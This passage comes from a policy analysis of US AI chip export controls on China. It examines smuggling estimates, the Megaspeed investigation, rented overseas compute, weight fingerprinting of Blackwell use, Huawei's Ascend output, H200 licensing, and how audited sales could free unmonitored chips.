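The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, used a similar method for 2024. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips that year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute in H100-equivalents, and the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The figures below are from Epoch AI's comparison.

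| Estimate | Period | Chips, median | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same study. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would affect all three.

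None of these estimates covers how the buyers arranged the chips. A single machine of 660,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, but if the chips were split into separate clusters of 300, the largest training run in that time would be about 9 × 10^23 operations.

### The Megaspeed case

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly 90% of the alleged compute in Epoch AI's list. No court has ruled against the defendants in the Super Micro case, and prosecutors have charged nobody at Megaspeed.

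Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could catalogue servers holding only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The suspicion that Megaspeed's chips reached China rests largely on the other 50,000, which might instead be in storage, in transit, or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

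US officials have confirmed that the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments cited in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

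The more serious claims come from the press. People familiar with the situation told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that Megaspeed arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws and has since announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted GPUs.

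Malaysia's position has also shifted. Its trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that there was no credible evidence or foreign request to justify investigating the subsidiary. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking customs records for re-exports and had not cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

If Megaspeed sent nothing to China, Epoch AI's alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents, and its estimate would also have to fall. If the allegations are true, a single buyer may have diverted more compute than CNAS's median estimate for the whole smuggling trade in 2024. The public still did not know where the 50,000 GPUs were 17 months after BIS inspected the company, which is enough time for a developer to complete five 90-day training runs.

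### Training in rented data centres

Instead of smuggling chips in, a developer can rent chips abroad and take its data to them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

The practice has since become a major source of compute. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In October 2026, before the remote access rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the share would be 24% by the end of that year and could reach 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the capacity is in South-East Asia,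 according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent worldwide, after subtracting the chips that companies keep for themselves. This is a very loose upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented, and it mainly shows that supply was not the constraint.

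People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could power about 500,000 H100s if all of it ran AI chips, but much of it probably runs ordinary cloud services.

Rented clusters can be much larger than most known smuggling orders. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, were going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to use. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The site would then equal about 90,000 H100s and could support a training run of about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

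Some parties can see such training better than others. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so its government may not know who is training. But the operator knows who pays the bills, and Nvidia requires its cloud partners to pass on some customer information. Neither source of information exists for a smuggled cluster in China. Moving a training run from Shanghai to Johor therefore probably makes it somewhat easier for outsiders to observe, even though the US government describes the move as evasion.

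### Hardware traces in Chinese models

Researchers can also examine finished models to find out which chips developers use. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Will DePue on 12 November 2026, examines the weights that Chinese companies release publicly.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Their layout depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches to those traces.

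He found Blackwell patterns in six models released since April 2026 by four companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a strongest match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

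This is good evidence that the companies had access to Blackwell chips when they started the models. It is weaker evidence that they used the chips throughout training, since a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. It also does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Blackwell chips and of using others in Thailand, and the patterns would look the same from either set of servers.

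DePue calculates that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips (equivalent to about 1,250 to 7,500 H100s) for two to three months, assuming the chips that started a model also trained it. If these figures are right, leading Chinese developers can build their main models on clusters that a few large black-market orders could supply.

### The reactions of November 2026

For about a month, reporters covered how Chinese companies responded to a new restriction before and after it took effect. On 12 November, a week before the remote access rule took effect, Reuters reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, published in The Business Times, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas Nvidia capacity and that other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it. Traders in China had also started stockpiling restricted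 chips because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling. The report relies on three unnamed people, two of whom described the stockpiling.

Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that after the rule came out, Chinese companies began exploring data centres in the United States and Europe, using local entities without obvious ties to China. The insiders called this risky and said that large enough clusters would be hard to find. They also said that China had several large clusters built from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these were "far from enough" to meet training demand.

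Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its spending on Nvidia chips and rentals to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

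| Reported response | Who could still observe the training |
|---|---|
| Reserving overseas capacity before the rule | The data-centre operator |
| Buying stockpiled chips in China | No outside body |
| Renting in the United States or Europe through a local entity | The operator, but under a misleading customer name |
| Moving spending to domestic chips | No outside body |
| Delaying or shrinking models | Nobody needs to, because the training does not happen |

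The reports do not show how much compute took each route. Delays and cancellations count as vanished compute, like the 10,000 chips that vanished in the example above, and spending planned for 2027 has not yet produced clusters. But the reports do suggest that the share that leaves and the share that vanishes can both be large when companies expect to lose access.

SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and use overseas data centres to run finished models. If they do, the rule would move training, the most important work, out of data centres whose operators at least keep customer records. This would be displacement in the strict sense, although those operators were not reporting the training to anyone.

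The companies' reactions are weak evidence about the effect of licence conditions, because a company that expects to be refused has little reason to care how burdensome the terms are. The remote access rule formally allows rentals with a licence, but the companies were reacting to something closer to a ban. Daniel Nishball, SemiAnalysis's research director, expected the rule to "close the door" to most remote access by Chinese labs. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still waiting to see how strictly BIS would enforce it.

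### Scrutiny without a ban

Cases in which a buyer moved because of scrutiny rather than a ban would be much more informative. The closest example is the hard-drive episode, in which the Chinese developer had rented the Malaysian servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that when Singapore tightened its oversight of AI exports, the Malaysian operator asked the developer to register a company in Malaysia instead, to avoid attention.

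The training stayed in the same country and only the name on the contract changed, so the share of training that left was zero, but the customer became harder to trace. Fear of a later refusal may also have contributed to the change, so the case does not isolate the effect of an audit.

A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. William might have avoided the inspection by splitting the order into smaller ones, but he apparently preferred to face it. This is one anecdote about someone already evading a ban, but it suggests that a buyer may try to fool an inspector instead of avoiding inspection.

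Chinese customers appear to use about half of Malaysia's capacity, even though Nvidia's terms include customer checks and a cap on Chinese business. If those terms were in force while that capacity filled up, the checks did not deter many tenants. Audits could deter more, because the checks asked for only "some" information, according to The Straits Times, and an operator's compliance form is much less intrusive than an auditor's visit.

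The history of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, gives some support to the idea that buyers prefer a lawful chip to a smuggled one, even when the lawful chip is slower. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20, which in practice stopped sales. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, demand on the grey market appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted. The episode also doesn't show how many buyers would still prefer a lawful chip if they had to accept inspections.

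The January 2026 chip rule might have shown how much training moves to smuggled or rented chips, because it allowed H200 sales to Chinese buyers under certain conditions. But Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and other chips, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### Whether restrictions push training out of sight

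Gomes (2026) argues in general terms that when governments restrict access "without governed alternatives", activity moves from places that outsiders can partly audit to places with minimal oversight. The paper, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is mainly about restricting AI models whose weights anyone can download. It draws on Sastry and others (2024), who expected people cut off from AI chips to turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud rentals. They expected the same where rules threatened users' privacy, which is closer to what an audit does.

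Gomes supports the argument with cases such as a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. These cases show that buyers evade bans, but not that bans reduce what the US government can observe, because a smuggled cluster in Beijing mostly replaces a lawful one there that it could not have inspected either.

His argument is also compatible with some export conditions. He expects that governments can keep more activity within reach of auditors if they pair restrictions with an alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud services. A chip sale with inspections is another such alternative. On his account, the buyers who still go elsewhere would mainly be those who specifically want to avoid oversight.

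The usual reply to the displacement argument is that illegal clusters are too expensive and too small to matter, and the evidence supports this for the largest training runs. Buying 32,500 smuggled H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a developer at least $400 million extra at the premiums above, and the insiders told the Wall Street Journal that smuggled clusters fell well short of demand. The delays at Moonshot and other companies also suggest that lost overseas compute is hard to replace quickly.

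The reply is much weaker for runs near 10^25 FLOP. Such a run needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, and one broker in Epoch AI's list reportedly handled 4,800. The premium on 3,250 chips would be about $40 million to $80 million, which a large company could pay if it badly wanted to keep a model secret. DePue estimates that the largest recent Chinese runs he examined were about this size. A condition meant to keep such runs visible will therefore work only if a company like this would rather accept it than pay the premium.

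## Allowing for chips from other suppliers

Smugglers and foreign data centres offer buyers American chips without the American terms. A buyer can also choose a chip from a maker outside Washington's reach. How much a government can ask in return for its chips depends on how good the other chip is and whether the buyer can get enough of them. For a single buyer,

costliest acceptable terms = (value of American chip − its price) − (value of best alternative − its price)

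Suppose an H200 is worth $60,000 to a developer in Shenzhen and costs $30,000, while a Huawei chip is worth $30,000 and costs $15,000. The developer gains $30,000 from the H200 and $15,000 from the Huawei chip, so it will put up with inspections and reports that cost it up to $15,000 per H200. If Huawei has sold out, the limit rises to $30,000. If Huawei releases a chip as good as the H200 at the same price, the limit falls to zero.

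### What makes another chip equal

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, according to Epoch AI. A developer can make up for this by using twice as many chips. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6,500 Ascend 950s, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 65,000. The extra chips would also require more power, cabling and repairs.

The gap in stated memory and networking specifications is much smaller. The 950DT, the version meant for training, has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). Nvidia lists 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200. Huawei's links between chips carry 2 terabytes a second, more than twice the H200's figure. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip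 to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei says it will soon be able to join up to 100,000 Ascend chips in one cluster. Such a cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if each chip had half the peak speed of an H100 and ran at 40% of that peak.

Whether Huawei's chips would reach 40% depends on software. Nvidia's CUDA has been used far more in large training runs than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In 2025, Huawei researchers reported reaching 30% of peak speed when training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer without Huawei's engineers might reach a lower percentage.

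Price matters less while Huawei cannot fill its orders, because a developer gains no bargaining power from a chip it cannot buy, however good the chip's specifications are. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia.

### How many chips China can make

Some estimates of Huawei's 2026 output count finished chips, and others count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A 910C, the model before the 950, contains two dies. The table converts each estimate to H100-equivalents, counting an Ascend 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as 60% of one. The 60% figure comes from DeepSeek's researchers, as cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

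| Figure for 2026 | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's plan as of 2025 | 600,000 910Cs | 360,000 |
| JP Morgan's forecast, also from 2025 | 800,000–850,000 dies | 240,000–255,000, if Huawei pairs them in 910Cs |
| Huawei's target as of May 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | 375,000 |

The 2025 plan comes from Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the bank's forecast from 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, and the newest target from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. JP Morgan also expected Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large dies. These figures are all plans, targets or forecasts, not counts of chips delivered.

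The 375,000 figure also overstates how much Huawei adds to training capacity. The 950PR is mainly for running trained models, and its memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second is a third of the H200's. Huawei scheduled the 950DT only for the last quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for the year at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.3% for 2025. The methods may differ, so the fall is uncertain, but neither estimate suggests that Huawei is catching up.

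Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures the 950PR without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer. Tom's Hardware therefore treats SMIC as the constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and estimated that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of its wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 75 dies of 700 square millimetres. Even if only 30% worked, 20,000 wafers would yield 450,000 dies a month, or 5.4 million a year. That is seven times Huawei's target, so unless Huawei gets far fewer wafers or the yield is far worse, something else is in short supply.

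Epoch AI says it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026. Yet Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. It could be using up a stockpile from before the US controls of December 2024, or it could have an unidentified supplier. A stockpile would run out, but a supplier could increase output, so forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on which it is.

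Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and says each generation roughly doubles the computing power of the last. If it made 750,000 of the new chips, its output would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by a third in 2027, from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, which could raise Huawei's output to a million. If a memory shortage halved the number of chips instead, output would stay at 375,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

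These totals show how many developers could switch to Chinese chips. They are a much weaker guide to the largest training run that could escape American terms, because one favoured developer could get a big share of the supply. The 65,000 Ascend 950s needed for 10^26 FLOP are about 9% of Huawei's target for 2026. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia to operate its models. If DeepSeek instead used them all for training at 30% of peak speed, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

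So far, Huawei has built nothing close in size to the largest American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's existing site in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Apart from those about Huawei's own Pangu models, the claims are mostly about DeepSeek, and their sources are interested parties or unnamed people. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

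DeepSeek released a preview of V4, adapted to run on Huawei hardware, in April 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips did some of the training. "Some" could mean anything from a small experiment to most of the run, and Huawei benefits if people assume it was most of the run. The Blackwell traces that DePue found in DeepSeek's recent work suggest Huawei's share was small, though they show only which chip a model was started on.

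In June a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, also attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government. Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes much less computing than pre-training, the main training run. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 910Cs perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a fifth of 10^25. The claim is plausible, but success at this scale does not show that Ascend chips can handle frontier pre-training.

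V5 would be a much better test. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) puts full training in the following year. But later in November, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascends (report carried by Hindustan Times).

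Both could be right if DeepSeek is running early experiments now and plans the main run for 2027. The 950DT's late release makes that likely. None of the sources is named, and DeepSeek did not respond to the Journal. The Journal's sources said V5 would be important if DeepSeek trained it *mainly* on Huawei's hardware, and an announcement that it used some Ascends would do little to establish that. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, a search like DePue's might at least show whether the model started on an Nvidia chip.

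### What China did with the H20 and H200

After the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security problems. In its notice of 31 July, the agency cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. No US law required tracking features, since the Chip Security Act was still a bill, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

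The regulator also informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new H20 orders, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, which cites the Financial Times. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* reports that Nvidia then sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

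The H200 is a better test because it is a much more powerful chip and BIS published a list of conditions for its export. The table covers the chips from application to delivery. The BIS figures include AMD's MI325X.

| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters' requests to BIS | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approvals | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Imports that Beijing was reportedly ready to approve | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
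| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Delivered to mainland companies | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | By November 2026 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) counts 21 approved applications in them. The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records still marked several of the largest orders as "not shipped".

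On 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that he included Hong Kong in that description. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in the following weeks. The later figures in the table come from unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If five companies got 10,000 chips each, the mainland received 50,000 H200s, less than 6% of what BIS had approved.

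Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $25,000 a chip, that is 96,000 chips, compared with 600,000 in the Hong Kong stockpile. The difference is probably because Nvidia still owned most of the stockpile. The Financial Times had reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

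Few of those chips could run in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 H200s would draw about 625 megawatts, more than the 581 megawatts of all the city's data centres. Beijing had nonetheless been steering buyers towards keeping most of their allowance there.

### Separating Washington's terms from Beijing's policy

US export conditions do not explain why so few H200s reached mainland China. Exporters applied to ship 3.4 million chips under those conditions, and each application had to include the customer's know-your-customer procedures, so Chinese buyers must have cooperated at least on paper. By May, BIS had approved about a quarter of those chips. The Chinese government was then reportedly willing to let in less than a quarter of the approved chips.

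Reporting at the time supports this. *Nvidia cracks Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026) called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier in March. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

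Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, a dealer's price for a server with eight H200s had passed 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, far above the smuggling premiums Epoch AI had recorded. A company paying that much would probably have accepted a lot of paperwork to buy an H200 legally.

US terms still had some effect. In April The Straits Times reported that disagreements over the terms of sale in both countries had held up shipments. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said two buyers named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. Because the January 2026 rule requires no regular inspections, the episode shows that large Chinese companies will tolerate light conditions but doesn't show whether they would let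 auditors in.

Beijing's reasons were mainly industrial. Officials considered making buyers explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to Patria.cz. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that they discussed tying imports to purchases of Chinese accelerators. By July they were offering companies limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, which is running finished models. China could then import the chips it most needed and reserve a large market for Huawei and Cambricon.

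Some buyers found another way around both governments' limits. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export limits, with a total list price of over $35 billion. For some work, then, buyers can use American chips that carry no conditions instead of ones that do.

Beijing's security complaint about the H20 deserves more attention from people writing monitoring terms. The complaint may have been a pretext, but it was aimed at location tracking, which the Chip Security Act would make compulsory. A buyer in Shanghai might be willing to have its chips report their location and still be unable to import them.

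### Whether restrictions build up rivals

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China should remain dependent on American technology. In April 2026 he said that DeepSeek launching first on Huawei would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He argued that a ban gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win, and that those customers fund better chips and rewrite their software for them, so that Huawei eventually sells the result abroad. Some officials in Washington apparently accepted part of this argument when they reopened H200 sales, hoping that access to a slightly older chip would slow China's push for independence.

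Their opponents say that factory capacity and memory supply limit Chinese chip output, so extra customers cannot raise it much. They also think China would build its own industry whatever the United States did. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* acknowledges the concern that controls encourage domestic production, but notes that China already pursues self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones improve. If the opponents are right, selling more American chips adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's.

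The two sides therefore predict different things:

| | If restrictions build up rivals | If manufacturing limits rivals |
|---|---|---|
| When the US tightens | Chinese output and sales rise quickly | Chinese chip prices rise, and output rises slowly |
| When the US loosens | Buyers return to American chips | Beijing limits imports anyway |
| Over several years | Chinese chips become good enough to export widely | Chinese chips stay scarce and several years behind |

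Sales in 2025 and 2026 partly support Nvidia's argument. Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips before Nvidia's. This was mostly a response to a ban. But Nvidia's opponents have been right about output so far. Prices of Huawei's 950PR rose by about 20% as orders arrived, suggesting that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting use of its chatbot so that it would have more computing power for training.

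The two occasions when Washington loosened its rules also count against Nvidia's argument, since Beijing discouraged the H20 and held back the H200. But both changes came after years of American bans, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect another reversal. Data from 2025 and 2026 can't rule out the possibility that they would have been readier to rely on Nvidia if the supply had been steady from the start.

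Much of the disagreement is about timing. Extra revenue cannot produce HBM this year, but it can pay for factories that produce it in 2029. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Wall Street Journal that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts, and that "it is going to take a while". A government that wants audit terms to last ten years should worry more about this delayed effect than one that wants them to last three.

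Limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold down the supply of Chinese chips, while limits on finished AI chips increase demand for them. Selling finished chips with conditions attached, while keeping the limits on machines and memory, would preserve more bargaining power than relaxing both sets of limits, provided Beijing let the chips in.

### Suppliers and governments outside China

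Nvidia's main rivals outside China are also American, so BIS can impose the same terms on them. BIS sets its thresholds by performance rather than manufacturer, and the H200 approvals included large orders for AMD. Google's AI chips have also become a major source of supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times Huawei's target for the whole year.

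A designer in South Korea or Europe could in theory offer a comparable chip without the American conditions. BIS might still claim authority under its foreign direct product rules, but it would need the local government's help to inspect records or punish a seller. If the United States required usage reports and South Korea required only a customs form, buyers would have a reason to prefer the Korean chip. Allied governments would need to agree on common conditions before such a chip existed, because afterwards they would have sales to protect.

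Allies already affect American bargaining power because they control exports to Chinese chipmakers. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that SMIC needs. If one of these allies relaxed its controls, Huawei could make more chips, and Chinese buyers would have less reason to accept conditions on Nvidia chips.

Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export law, since Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them. The warning may deter data centre operators that also buy from Nvidia, but it gives BIS no reports about what Ascend chips are used to compute. Malaysia could get those reports by applying its planned disclosure rules to every large data centre in the country, whoever made the chips.

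## Allowing for supplied chips that free others

Large Chinese internet companies use Nvidia chips that predate the controls, smuggled chips, a growing number of Huawei chips, and chips rented abroad. If such a company buys more chips under audit, it can move permitted work onto them and use the unmonitored chips this frees to train more models, without breaking any term of the sale.

### A worked example

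A hypothetical company owns 100,000 unmonitored H100s. It uses 60,000 for serving (running finished models for customers) and 40,000 for training new models. It then buys 50,000 more H100s on condition that it uses them only for serving, and an auditor confirms that it does.

The company moves as much serving as it can onto the audited chips. Serving then needs only 10,000 of the older chips, which leaves 90,000 for training. At the rates used earlier, the largest training run the company could complete in 90 days rises from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 2.8 × 10^26. The auditor now monitors a third of the company's chips, up from none, but unmonitored training capacity has more than doubled.

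The general rule is:

compute freed = the smaller of the new supply and the permitted work it can take over

If the company had bought 80,000 audited chips, it would still have freed only 60,000, because it had no more serving work to move onto them. A start-up with no other chips would free none.

The rule is more accurate if it counts work instead of chips. A model reads much of its contents from memory for each word it generates, so serving speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while training depends more on computing power. The H200 has three times the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950PR but only about twice its computing power. One H200 could therefore take over the serving work of about three 950PRs, which together have about 1.5 times its computing power. On paper, the sale would free more computing power than it supplied, although the 950PR is poorly suited to training.

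### What reduces the effect

The sale may lead the buyer to serve more customers. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and limited usage again after an update in October. A company turning customers away would probably use some of its new chips to serve them.

However, growth in the company's serving needs reduces the effect only if the sale causes that growth. Suppose those needs were going to grow from 60,000 chips to 85,000 anyway. The company would have 15,000 chips left for training without the sale and 65,000 with it, so the difference is still 50,000. DeepSeek's decision in November to restrict its chatbot and prioritize training suggests that developers do move chips between serving and training when they run short. These shortages arose mostly under a ban, but a company that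 buys chips under conditions would face the same choice.

The sale may also replace a purchase of other chips. If the company would otherwise have bought 15,000 unmonitored chips from Huawei, the net effect falls by 15,000. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects this kind of substitution to be small, because Huawei's peak production will fall well short of Chinese demand and Beijing can reserve part of the market for domestic chips. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese supply. Huawei's failure to meet demand in 2026 supports IFP's view for now, though a buyer in 2028 may have more choice.

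Freed chips may also be scattered across small sites or lack fast links. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training. It estimates that rented chips abroad are about a fifth of China's total compute but a third of its frontier-usable compute. If all the rented chips are frontier-usable, then by these estimates about half the compute inside China is in large enough clusters.

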